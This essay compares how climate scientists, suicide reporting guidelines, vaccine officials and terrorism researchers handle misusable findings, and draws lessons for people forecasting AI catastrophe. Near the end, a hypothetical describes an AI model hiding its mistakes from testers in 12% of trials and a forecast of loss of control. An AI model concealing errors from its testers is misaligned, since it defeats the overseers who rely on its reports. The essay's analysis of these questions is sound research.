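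The measurements are better evidence that scientists understated their projections than of why they did. Glaciologists had poor models of how ice sheets break up, so they could have underestimated sea-level rise even if they weren't afraid of seeming dramatic. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that they examined only a small share of climate projections. Still, their comparison is a reminder that restraint can produce errors too, even though it feels safe to scientists.

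In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues called the possibility that climate change could lead to the collapse of societies or even human extinction "dangerously underexplored", and partly blamed climate scientists' habit of erring on the side of least drama. They said IPCC reports paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given its probability. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C, but it puts the chance of more than 4.5°C at 18%. Kemp and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of systems such as the food supply.

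Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied later that year in the same journal that researchers had, if anything, paid too much attention to extreme futures. Thousands of studies had used a very high emissions scenario that the three considered implausible. They also worried that apocalyptic talk about the climate could harm young people's mental health and encourage rash or despotic policies, just as fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s had encouraged governments to adopt coercive measures such as forced sterilisation. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

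Both sides can be right about the research. A scientist can run a model with extreme emissions to see what happens to crop yields without asking whether a government would survive the result. The objection about emissions is still good, because warming of 4°C is much less likely if the world burns less coal than the scenario assumes. Kemp and colleagues had conceded that cheaper renewable energy might keep emissions below that scenario. The concern about despotism gives researchers a reason to be careful about which remedies they suggest, but a weak reason not to study catastrophes, since governments unprepared for a disaster may also act rashly.

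People can misuse even a sensible correction to an extreme scenario. Critics of climate science and President Trump have claimed that the IPCC admitted its catastrophic projections were false. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Did the IPCC Admit It Lied About Climate Change Projections?* rates the claim false because scientists had revised an assessment, not admitted to lying.

### What warnings do to trust and to readers

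Many scientists fear losing credibility if they go beyond reporting facts. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 1,235 Americans, who read a post by an invented climate scientist. In some versions he only reported a finding, and in others he urged action in general or supported a specific policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. The result counts against the idea that any advocacy ruins a scientist's reputation, though a single post by a stranger can't show what years of campaigning would do.

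Later studies are consistent with these results, though they didn't repeat the experiment exactly. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that about half wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy. Taking sides between political parties appears riskier. Floyd Zhang reported in 2023 that Trump supporters trusted *Nature* considerably less after learning that the journal had endorsed Joe Biden for president.

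Distress about climate change is better documented than distress about AI, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In a study published in 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that humanity was doomed, and more than 45% said these feelings affected their daily lives. In a 2024 survey of nearly 16,000 Americans of the same age, Eric Lewandowski and colleagues found that 58% were very or extremely worried and 38% reported an effect on daily life. Neither survey can show how much of this distress comes from the way scientists write. Respondents also see floods and fires, and many in the 2021 survey felt that their governments had betrayed them.

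An experiment by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, isolated the effect of gloomy messages about climate change. These messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other message tested. But they also reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, which a campaigner who measured only willingness to share would miss.

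### What carries over to AI

People who warn about AI also name dates, as Coxon did when he mentioned the end of the decade. Readers can easily turn "could by 2030" into "will in 2030", and if the decade ends quietly, critics will call that a refutation. Hostile readers seem to behave similarly in both fields, inventing a quotation for Schneider and others about Yudkowsky and nuclear strikes. In both fields, the worst outcomes may deserve attention even if they are improbable.

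Climate warnings and AI warnings rest on very different science. Climate modellers disagree about clouds and ice, but their models share the same basic physics and they compare the results systematically. They also have a long series of measurements, which let Brysse and colleagues check old projections of sea level. AI researchers can measure what a system can do and how it behaves in tests, but they have no accepted model for turning those results into a probability of extinction, and no measurement that shows whether the danger is rising as forecast. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors that when the causes of something are poorly understood, they should describe the evidence and the degree of agreement without assigning even a level of confidence. Most forecasts of extinction from AI would fall under that rule.

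AI also had no official body like the IPCC until recently. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by governments after a 2023 summit in Britain, now fills part of the gap. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026. Like the IPCC's reports, it summarises research and does not recommend policies. The first edition recorded that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. A researcher can therefore cite the report to show that the concern is respectable, but not to support a particular probability.

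Governments nominate experts to advise on the report but, unlike with the IPCC's work, do not approve the text line by line. This lets the writers work faster and stops any government from weakening a sentence, but no government has committed itself to the wording. In August 2025 the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and asked it for an annual summary that informs policy without prescribing it, much as the IPCC does. The panel can assess only existing research, which so far includes no agreed account of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

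## What does public health do when true findings can be misused?

Climate scientists mostly face people who exaggerate or deny their findings. In public health, people sometimes die after an accurate report, and researchers have studied this most thoroughly for news coverage of suicides.

### Guidelines for reporting suicide

*Preventing suicide* (2023) is the fourth version of a guide for journalists that the World Health Organization (WHO) first issued in 2000. WHO asks journalists to leave out the method, the place and the details of any suicide note, and to tell readers where to find help. It also asks them not to blame the death on a single cause, such as the end of a relationship, because suicide usually has several causes and readers with the same trouble may identify with the person who died. It recommends putting stories on an inside page rather than the front page, and writing "increasing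 suicide rates" rather than "suicide epidemic".

Under WHO's guidelines, a newspaper can still report that a famous actor died by suicide, describe his life and what his death means to others, and publish national statistics. WHO accepts that editors will find some suicides too newsworthy to ignore. If they decide to mention the method, it asks them to do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. The guidelines are usually voluntary, although some countries' press codes include them.

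There is fairly strong evidence that news reports of suicide can lead to more deaths. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 20 studies. Total suicides were 13% higher, with a margin of error from 8% to 18%, for a period of typically about a month after news of a celebrity's suicide. When reports mentioned the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. Some of those people might otherwise have used another method, but the rise in total suicides suggests that many would not have died at all. An additional article about suicide in general made no measurable difference to the number of suicides.

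These studies compared suicides before and after the news, so they can't prove that the news caused the increase. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found signs that researchers had left studies with weaker results unpublished, which would make the 13% too high. More importantly for a question about framing, none of the studies rated news reports by how well they followed the guidelines, so the results can't show how much difference careful reporting makes.

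The most famous test of the guidelines took place on Vienna's subway. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that suicides there rose sharply from 1984 until mid-1987, when a working group drew up guidelines and began talking to the newspapers. The number then fell by 75% and stayed low for five years. Suicides and attempts together fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*.

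The numbers are small, and the guidelines came at the end of a steep rise, when some decline was likely anyway. Five low years are harder to dismiss as chance. But *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* identifies no other such site where anyone has tested press guidelines.

WHO attributes the fall in suicides on Vienna's underground to less sensational reporting. Sonneck and colleagues, however, describe an agreement not to report the cases, and the press reported no suicides on the underground in 1988. So Vienna is better evidence for not reporting suicides than for reporting them carefully.

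Researchers have shown that guidelines for reporting on suicide change what newspapers print, but not that they save lives. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After the guidelines came out, news reports were 33% more likely to leave out the method and 16% more likely to avoid blaming a single cause. Only three of the studies counted suicides. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a margin of error from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Austria had the largest fall, especially in regions where newspapers worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines.

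Researchers have used randomised trials, a stronger method, to test stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) analysed six trials with 633 people who were already vulnerable. Those who saw such a story had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The four trials that measured willingness to seek help showed no clear effect on it.

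The trials followed people for four weeks at most and measured suicidal thoughts rather than deaths. The comparison groups saw material unrelated to suicide. The trials therefore support publishing hopeful stories, but they can't show that adding a hopeful paragraph to a report of an actual death makes it safer. An AI researcher who ends a frightening forecast with something readers can do is relying on that untested idea.

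### Openness about vaccines

Officials fear that people who read an accurate account of a vaccine's side effects will refuse it, even though it would protect them. In 2021, Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested whether openness has this effect in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. The study had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some read a text that openly described a vaccine's good or bad features, and others read vague reassurance.

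Openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to be vaccinated, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Health officials can't avoid the trade-off by being vague, but the experiment doesn't show how much acceptance they should give up for trust. During a deadly outbreak, every refused vaccination may matter more than the authorities' reputation next year. Petersen and colleagues measured what people said after reading one text, not how many got vaccinated or how long the additional trust lasted. Openness may sometimes reduce acceptance only slightly. In a British experiment with 2,097 people, detailed information about COVID-19 vaccines, including trial results, had no significant effect on whether they intended to be vaccinated.

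Secrecy and unclear communication also do harm. In the survey reported in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccine said that scientists' and politicians' statements about the disease had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 61% felt that key information had been missing, such as harms and uncertainties. Their answers are consistent with the experiment, although people are not always good judges of why they believe something, and those who already distrust a vaccine may readily blame the officials who recommend it.

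### Do vaccine researchers hold back findings?

In August 2018 the science journalist Melinda Wenner Moyer argued in *The New York Times* that fear of vaccine opponents was damaging vaccine research. Some scientists had been reluctant to talk to her about unexpected results. She concluded that researchers were censoring themselves, playing down unwelcome findings and perhaps avoiding studies that might produce them. The American Society for Clinical Pathology's *Op-Ed* (2018) quotes her as writing that opponents of vaccination "are increasingly getting their way".

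One writer whose work she linked to, a longtime critic of the anti-vaccine movement, objected on his blog, Respectful Insolence (2018), that her article somewhat misrepresented his position on whether certain studies deserved funding. Rejecting a badly designed study isn't censorship, but rejecting a good one for fear of the answer is. The two decisions can look the same from outside, and funders who reject a good study out of fear may sincerely believe they are rejecting it for its design.

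Moyer's interviews are good evidence that some researchers felt pressure, but they can't show how many findings were withheld. Such findings are hard to count because nobody outside the laboratory knows they exist.

A Canadian case shows what the public can lose if such findings are withheld. In 2009 Danuta Skowronski and her colleagues found that people who had received the previous winter's flu vaccine were more likely to fall ill with the new pandemic strain. Opponents of vaccination could easily exploit that finding, but it was also useful, and several provinces postponed much of their seasonal vaccination that autumn because of it. The researchers published in 2010 and said that some hidden difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people might explain the result.

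Scientists could reasonably want to repeat such a surprising study before announcing the result. But if they insist on repeating studies only when the results are unwelcome, the published research will make vaccines look better than they are, and even doctors who read all of it will be unable to tell.

### Early advice on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public from the coronavirus, but that health workers who couldn't get them would be at risk. In March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious diseases, said on television that people had no reason to walk around in masks, and mentioned the danger of a shortage. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. Fauci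 said in June that public health experts had worried because masks were very scarce.

Fauci's June remark suggests that the shortage influenced the advice. Many critics go further and infer from those statements that officials knew masks worked and lied to prevent hoarding, but other evidence counts against a deliberate lie. In a private email in early February, Fauci had told a former health secretary that an ordinary shop-bought mask would do little to keep the virus out, and he had no reason to mislead her. Scientists also learned during the spring how often people without symptoms spread the disease, which strengthened the case for masks on people who seemed healthy.

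Officials most likely doubted that masks would help the public much, feared a shortage, and expressed their doubt more firmly than the evidence allowed. They had little evidence either way. A large trial in Bangladesh later found that promoting surgical masks in villages reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 11%, a modest benefit.

The shortage also couldn't justify all of the advice. Hospitals didn't need scarves or home-made cloth masks, so officials could have suggested those to the public from the start. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned in March 2020 that people would notice the contradiction in being told that masks were useless to them but vital to medical staff. Medical staff have closer contact with patients and training in how to wear a mask, which could reconcile the two statements, but a short public warning did not explain this.

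### The "Proximal Origin" messages

The other disputed case from the same weeks is about where the virus came from. On 17 March 2020 Kristian Andersen, Andrew Rambaut, Ian Lipkin, Edward Holmes and Robert Garry published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They concluded that nobody had purposely manipulated the virus. They added that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", and such scenarios include an accident with a natural virus.

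In 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained private messages between the scientists, which soon became public. In early February 2020 Andersen had called a laboratory escape "so friggin' likely". Rambaut worried about the uproar that would follow "if anyone serious accused the Chinese of even accidental release". Since they had no evidence of engineering and could not tell an escape from natural evolution, he suggested they be content to attribute the virus to natural processes. Andersen agreed this was reasonable, though he said he hated when politics got into science.

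On 20 February Andersen told an editor at *Nature*, which rejected the paper, that he and his co-authors could not rule out a laboratory origin from the data. In April, a month after publication, he wrote to them that he was still not fully convinced that nobody had grown the virus in a laboratory.

The messages show private doubt and concern about the political consequences, but not that the concern produced the conclusion. Andersen and Garry told the committee in July 2023 that evidence had changed their minds. For example, one unusual feature of the virus had made them suspicious until they saw a very similar one in coronaviruses from pangolins. They denied that anyone had pressured them. The paper also says, just before the disputed conclusion, that it was impossible at the time to prove or disprove the remaining theories.

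This defence is convincing for the claim about deliberate engineering and for the early February messages, since people are entitled to voice suspicions to colleagues and then drop them. It is less convincing for the word "plausible". Andersen's messages of 20 February and April suggest he still took some laboratory scenarios seriously shortly before and after he signed a paper that called all of them implausible. He and his colleagues may still be right about the origin. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. If Andersen and his colleagues had written the same in 2020, their paper would have been more accurate and their private messages would have contained little to embarrass them.

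### Open rules and private decisions

The suicide guidelines mostly tell journalists how to report a fact, while the mask advice and, according to its critics, the "Proximal Origin" paper kept part of the truth from the public. But journalists who follow the guidelines also leave things out, so omission alone can't be the difference.

It matters more whether readers need the omitted information. Hardly anyone needs to know the method to understand the news of an actor's suicide, though there are exceptions. Residents who want a safety barrier on a bridge have to name the bridge, and a newspaper that applied the guidelines rigidly couldn't help them. By contrast, shoppers in March 2020 were deciding whether to cover their faces, and they needed an honest estimate of how much masks might help.

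The suicide guidelines are also public, so anyone can read what newspapers leave out and why, and a reader who learns of the rule has no reason to feel deceived. Officials could have been as open about masks, by saying that they might help a little, that hospitals were running out, and that people should leave the medical ones for nurses. Some shoppers would have ignored the request, and nurses might have suffered for it. That harm would have come from honesty, like the refusals in the vaccine experiment. But overstating doubts about masks to prevent hoarding works only as long as the public doesn't know that officials are doing it.

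An AI company resembles the newspaper that leaves out the method when it announces that its model can find security holes but keeps the unpatched ones secret. Readers learn about the danger without learning how to cause it, and the company can tell them what it is withholding. A researcher who privately thought extinction fairly likely but published that it was implausible, to prevent panic or attacks on AI companies, would be doing what the critics accuse Andersen and his colleagues of doing.

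### The shooting at the CDC

On 8 August 2025 a man fired hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer, David Rose. The gunman also died. State investigators said he had left writings about his discontent with the COVID-19 vaccines and wanted to make the public aware of it. He reportedly blamed a vaccine for his depression. Some weeks before the shooting he had spoken of suicide, and someone had contacted the police.

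Later that month more than 750 current and former employees of the federal health department wrote to its head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and to Congress. They said the attack was not random, and accused Kennedy of endangering the country's health by repeatedly spreading inaccurate information. They objected to his statements about vaccines and to his description of the CDC as a "cesspool of corruption", which, unlike a claim about a medicine, is an accusation against an organisation with a known address.

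The department replied that Kennedy stood firmly with the CDC's staff, and that anyone who linked its reforms to a mass shooter's violence was trying to "politicize a tragedy". Kennedy condemned political violence and said that too little was known about the motive. He also complained that officials had told the public things that weren't always true during the pandemic.

The department's reply does not answer the main complaint, which was about false statements, not reforms. Kennedy's own point about the motive is stronger. Investigators reported what the gunman believed but not where he had learned it, and many people had been spreading false claims about the vaccines since long before Kennedy took office in February 2025. The evidence that Kennedy influenced the gunman is therefore weaker than the evidence that AI warnings influenced Daniel Moreno-Gama, who named the people whose videos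 had convinced him. What is known about the causes doesn't justify holding Kennedy responsible for the shooting while saying that those people had nothing to do with the attack on Altman's home.

People can judge a speaker by whether a statement was true and how carefully the speaker had checked it. In 2021 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, called the COVID-19 vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made", although very large safety studies contradict this. The public gains nothing from a false statement of that kind, so no benefit offsets even a small risk of violence. A health secretary can also consult the department's experts and has more influence than almost anyone else who speaks about vaccines.

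In June 2021 the CDC itself warned that the vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna probably caused inflammation of the heart in rare cases, mostly in young men. This warning was also alarming, and a disturbed reader could have used it as a reason to attack a vaccine maker. But doctors needed to know which symptoms to look for. In October, Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to men under 30 and offered them Pfizer's instead. The CDC said how rare the problem was and continued to recommend vaccination, which it could do because it had counted the cases and knew roughly how many people had been vaccinated.

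An AI researcher who forecasts extinction has no such count to give, so his readers have even more need to know how he reached the forecast and how unsure he is.

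## What do terrorism researchers hold back, and why?

Like journalists who follow the suicide guidelines, terrorism researchers have to consider readers who might imitate what they read about. Attackers wrote much of the material these researchers study for such readers, so the researchers withhold some of it. They have also seen governments misuse warnings about terrorism, and that experience is more relevant to people who forecast an AI catastrophe than the risk of imitation is.

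### Manifestos and archives

In 2026, after an attack in Montreal, a Canadian news outlet published the full manifesto attributed to the attacker. In *Why We Don’t Share Extremist Manifestos*, Galloway and Perry (2026) objected that such texts are propaganda, written to win recruits and to make the attacker remembered, and that publishing them helps the attacker do both. They cite the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's theory that people who feel humiliated or rejected look for another way to matter. They accept that investigators and researchers may need to read manifestos to recognise warning signs, but think the public rarely needs to.

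New Lines Magazine's *We Need to Talk About How We Cover Terrorism* defends a more open approach. It praises New Zealand's restraint after the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, but argues that it was right to analyse the writings of the man who attacked a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, because people needed to understand how such ideas were spreading. The two views are largely compatible, since a writer can explain the conspiracy theory behind an attack in a paragraph, quoting a few words, without reprinting the document or linking to it. EDMO's *Blog Guidelines* tell researchers who write about disinformation for its website to avoid links to hateful language.

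Researchers still need the original propaganda. Aaron Zelin, an American researcher, collected jihadist videos and texts on Jihadology, a website open to everyone. Online Jihad's *How Jihadist Groups exploit Western researchers to promote their theology* (2019) reported that jihadist groups shared their material through the site and recommended it to sympathisers because nobody removed anything from it. Winter (2019), in *Researching Jihadist Propaganda*, thought that such collections were more important than ever, despite the possible misuse, because they gave more researchers access.

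Later that year the site restricted its most sensitive material to people with academic, government, press or humanitarian email addresses, according to *The Development of the Framework for Research Ethics in Terrorism Studies (FRETS)* (Morrison, Silke and McGowan, 2021). This seems a reasonable compromise, although it excludes independent researchers with ordinary addresses.

### Does news coverage lead to more attacks?

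The case against publicity depends partly on the claim that coverage of one attack encourages others. The economist Michael Jetter has produced the best-known evidence for it. He couldn't just compare coverage with later attacks, because a group that has begun a bombing campaign will get more coverage and also carry out more bombings. He needed something that changed how much newspapers wrote about terrorism without affecting the terrorists, so he used natural disasters in the United States, such as a hurricane in Florida, which leave *The New York Times* less room to cover a bombing abroad.

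Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, applied this method to 61,132 days with attacks in 201 countries. He estimated that one additional article in the newspaper leads to 1.4 more attacks in the same country in the following week, with about three casualties.

In that figure, the number of *New York Times* articles stands for news coverage in general, because when the paper drops a foreign story to cover a hurricane, other outlets probably drop it too. An editor who cut a single article would therefore not prevent 1.4 attacks. The estimate also applies mainly to attacks minor enough for a hurricane to displace, and less to those that every newspaper would cover anyway. In an earlier version, *Blowing Things Up* (2015), Jetter estimated that an additional article led to 11 to 15 percent more attacks and only one or two casualties, so the exact size of the effect seems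 to depend on how he did the analysis.

The method assumes that American disasters affect foreign terrorists only through the news. The disasters might also distract American officials from counterterrorism, but that would tend to increase attacks abroad, so the method would understate the effect of coverage. Jetter's *Terrorism and the Media* (2017), which studies American television coverage of al-Qaeda, relies on a similar assumption that is more doubtful because it uses deaths from disasters worldwide. A severe earthquake in Pakistan could have disrupted al-Qaeda directly, and attacks would then fall along with coverage even if coverage had no effect. Global Coalition's *Does media attention encourage terrorism and facilitate recruitment?* puts the effect of al-Qaeda coverage at one to two additional attacks worldwide in the following week.

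Researchers also disagree about how to measure attention. Earlier studies, including Jetter's, count articles or internet searches, whereas *Can News Draw Blood?* measures the share of television news devoted to terrorism. The difference matters because a growing newspaper may print more articles about terrorism without giving the subject more prominence.

Jetter's results are some evidence that publicity encourages attacks, at least by organisations that seek it. But he did not compare articles that named or quoted attackers with articles that didn't, so his work can't show how much a more restrained report would help. Studies of suicide reporting have the same limitation.

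### Refusing to name attackers

Families of people killed in American mass shootings have campaigned since 2012 for news outlets to stop naming the killers. In 2018, the criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis similarly asked journalists to leave out the killers' names and photographs but report everything else. They had good reason, since some attackers have said they wanted fame, and several studied earlier killers closely.

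Nobody has shown that the policy prevents attacks. The physicist Sherry Towers and colleagues reported in 2015 that mass killings in the United States made another one more likely for about 13 days. Lankford and Sara Tomek later examined American mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and found no short-term clustering beyond what chance would produce. Neither study compared killings in which the press named the killer with those in which it did not. A good test would be hard to arrange because attacks are rare and one outlet's restraint makes little difference if others publish the name.

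After the Christchurch shootings, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, refused to say the attacker's name. The Buffalo attacker nevertheless found the Christchurch attacker's video and manifesto online and copied ideas and methods from him. Leaving the name out of mainstream news may therefore have the least effect on the people most likely to imitate an attacker. It could still discourage someone who wants to be famous among ordinary people, and most readers lose very little by not knowing the name. A reporter investigating whether police missed earlier warnings has a better reason to use it.

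Phillips (2018), in *The Oxygen of Amplification*, gives broader advice, based on interviews with 50 people with inside knowledge of the American news media. The reporters knew that even hostile coverage could make extremists more prominent. Many were just as worried about staying silent, partly because a less careful reporter might cover the story instead. Phillips suggests asking whether a story has already spread beyond the group it concerns, whether the public would benefit from it, and whether someone could use it to do harm. She also advises against centring the story on the attacker. Phillips did not test whether following this advice reduces violence.

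### The people researchers study

Researchers also hold back the names of people who have attacked no one. J. M. Berger, who studies extremism, once ranked the most influential white nationalists on Twitter, and some of them used their rankings to promote themselves. In a later study he named only Richard Spencer, who was already the movement's public face. Conway (2021) says in *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics* that identifying individual users is "almost never necessary". If a researcher wrongly or carelessly labels someone an extremist, that person may lose their job. The person may even be a child. In 2020 Britain banned a far-right group whose founder was allegedly a 13-year-old Estonian boy.

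Researchers can't promise complete secrecy, though. Interviewers for Boston College's Belfast Project told former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that nobody would release their recordings while they were alive. Police went to court for the recordings in 2011 and eventually obtained some of them. Morrison and colleagues advise researchers to tell participants in advance that confidentiality has limits, including when someone reveals a planned attack.

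Conway (2024), in *Ethics Issues*, gives a simple rule for when to report an online post, which is when it contains three of four details: target, method, timing and place. Daniel Moreno-Gama's remark to a reporter about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs" probably would not have met this threshold, since it suggested a type of target and perhaps a method but no time or place. The rule suits a researcher who must find the few posts that look like plans among thousands of violent ones, but it requires too much detail for someone who is already talking to one worrying person.

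Few of these norms are formal rules. Conway wrote in 2021 that terrorism research still had no code of ethics. VOX-Pol, a European network that studies online extremism, has an *Ethical Guidelines* page that refers readers to general guidance by other organisations. FRETS, the framework by Morrison and colleagues, is a list of yes-or-no questions for university ethics committees.

For *Catch 22*, Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues interviewed 39 researchers of online extremism, nine of whom had received death threats. Many wanted more support from their universities but feared that stricter ethics reviews would block their work. Some handled the risks privately without telling the ethics committee. If a university stops research whenever someone declares a risk, researchers will probably declare fewer risks.

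### The 2005 paper on the milk supply

Researchers who find a weakness that terrorists could exploit must decide how much of it to publish. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a mathematical analysis of a hypothetical attack on the American milk supply for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services asked the Academy not to publish the paper, calling it a "road map for terrorists". The journal delayed the paper while the Academy's leaders met officials, then published it that summer.

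Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial. He argued that the important information was already public and that the analysis could help government and industry protect the milk supply. The department still disagreed. Its spokesman said that if the Academy was wrong, the department would have to deal with the consequences.

Alberts's argument about the benefits is good, because dairy companies are more likely to pay for protection if the public knows it is needed. His point about public information is weaker, because collecting scattered facts and working out which ones matter takes skill that an attacker may lack. But officials had an interest in keeping an embarrassing weakness quiet, so their judgement was not neutral. No such attack has happened since, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because an attack was unlikely whether or not the paper appeared.

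### When governments misuse a warning

Governments can misuse a warning on a far larger scale than a lone attacker can. In 2000 the political scientist Laurie Mylroie argued in a book that Iraq had been behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, although American investigators had found no good evidence for this. Paul Wolfowitz, who became deputy defence secretary the next year, took the theory seriously. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief at the time, says in his memoir that Wolfowitz raised it at a meeting in April 2001. The theory helped some officials believe what they were already inclined to believe, but it did not cause the invasion of Iraq by itself, and the Bush administration relied more on claims about weapons.

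In 2007 two analysts at the New York Police Department, Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, published a report on how Muslims in Western countries became terrorists. The signs they listed included growing a beard, giving up cigarettes and getting involved in community issues. They had studied people involved in about a dozen plots, but not the far larger number who did the same things and never hurt anyone. The department was already secretly monitoring mosques and cafés in Muslim neighbourhoods, so the report can't have started the surveillance, but it made the surveillance easier to justify. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the unit that mapped these neighbourhoods had not produced any terrorism investigations in the previous six years. Silber replied to critics that the police had followed court-approved rules and faced real plots, which may be true but doesn't make the listed signs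 useful evidence.

People who studied terrorism also came under suspicion. In 2008 British police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate student at Nottingham University, after he downloaded an al-Qaeda manual from an American government website for his research. Morrison and colleagues write that the police held him for seven days, released him without charge, and later paid him £20,000 to settle his claim.

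The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the early 2000s that officials, journalists and experts who benefit from public fear greatly exaggerate the threat of terrorism. He and the engineer Mark Stewart put an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million. They calculated that the increase in American security spending after 2001 would be worthwhile only if it prevented 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010.

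Daniel Byman, who had worked for the 9/11 Commission, asked in the title of a reply to Mueller whether his corrective went too far. One objection is that attacks may have been rare partly because governments worked to prevent them, and another is that past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a nuclear attack. Mueller answered the nuclear point by listing 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome. With a 50% chance at each, their overall chance would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. But at 80% each it would be more than 1%, and a group that overcame the first ten obstacles would probably be better than average at the rest. People who estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the chances of several steps face the same difficulty.

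In *Disciplining Terror* (2013), the sociologist Lisa Stampnitzky focuses less on experts' motives. Until the early 1970s, she writes, American analysts mostly discussed what is now called terrorism as insurgency, a tactic that people chose for reasons. A new group of experts then formed around the word "terrorism", which increasingly implied that the violence was irrational and evil. They never gained control over who counted as an expert, so officials and journalists could choose whoever suited them. After 2001, even trying to explain why terrorists acted could look like excusing them. AI forecasting has no agreed qualifications either, and governments can easily find credentialed pessimists or optimists to support their position on regulating AI.

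Some researchers who advise governments have used their position to argue against exaggeration. Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, who has advised American officials since the 1970s, wrote in 2008 that fear had made al-Qaeda a nuclear power although it was not known to have a single nuclear weapon. Morrison and colleagues defend working with governments. They acknowledge the charge that such research can support deception and human rights abuses, but reply that government money doesn't make research unethical as long as the researchers remain independent. That condition is sensible, but an independent researcher's conclusions can be misused too, and none of the six parts of FRETS covers what a government may do with them.

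### Which norms apply to AI risk?

The norms on publicity apply mainly to people who write about the attack on Altman's home. They can explain the argument of the document police say the accused was carrying without reprinting it or repeating the names and addresses in it. The interview that Andy Mills released after the attack is a harder case. It gave the accused publicity, and he had shown an interest in how many people excused Luigi Mangione. But it is some of the best evidence of what he had read and believed, and people on both sides of the dispute need it. A written summary with short quotations would have preserved most of that evidence and given him less publicity.

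The norms on operational detail apply to some measured findings, such as a report that a model can break into computer systems. They have little bearing on a forecast of extinction, which contains no instructions to remove. Phillips asks whether a story has already spread. Forecasts of extinction from AI are already in bestselling books and parliamentary debates, so that question gives no reason for silence either.

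The history of threat inflation is more useful to forecasters. The New York Police Department published a report on radicalisation in 2007, and in 2009 it added a statement that the report did not justify religious or ethnic profiling. By then, police forces elsewhere had been reading the original for two years. If AI researchers can foresee that a government might use their forecast to justify an AI race or the surveillance of critics, they can say in the first edition that it supports neither.

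## When does care about misuse become self-censorship?

Care about misuse becomes self-censorship when researchers withhold, delay or weaken a finding they believe is sound because of how people may receive it. Adding that a forecast doesn't justify an arms race is not self-censorship, because the forecast stays the same. One test is to imagine someone who reads the published version and then sees the original draft. If the draft would give that reader reason to judge the danger, its probability or the evidence differently, the researcher has changed the finding as well as the framing.

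By this test, a writer who replaces "AI may slaughter our children" with "AI may cause human extinction" has only changed the framing. Replacing it with "AI may have serious social effects" is self-censorship, because readers no longer learn that extinction is at stake. Self-censorship can be justified, but it needs a much better reason than a change of framing does.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI model hid its mistakes from testers in 12% of trials. Partly because of this, she estimates a 20% chance that people will lose control of such systems within ten years. She worries that the forecast could drive some reader to violence.

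A researcher could delay publication, which is easy to defend if the delay has a fixed end and somebody uses the time to reduce the danger, as when a company repairs security holes before describing them. Waiting for public anger at AI companies to fade has no fixed end. If a parliament votes on AI rules in the meantime, the delay affects the vote just as suppressing the warning would.

She could leave the 20% out of the abstract but keep it in the paper. Nobody could then say that she had hidden it, but many readers read only the abstract. If the paper is mainly about the experiment and mentions the forecast in passing, leaving it out of the abstract is ordinary editing. If the forecast is the paper's main conclusion, she has withheld it from those readers.

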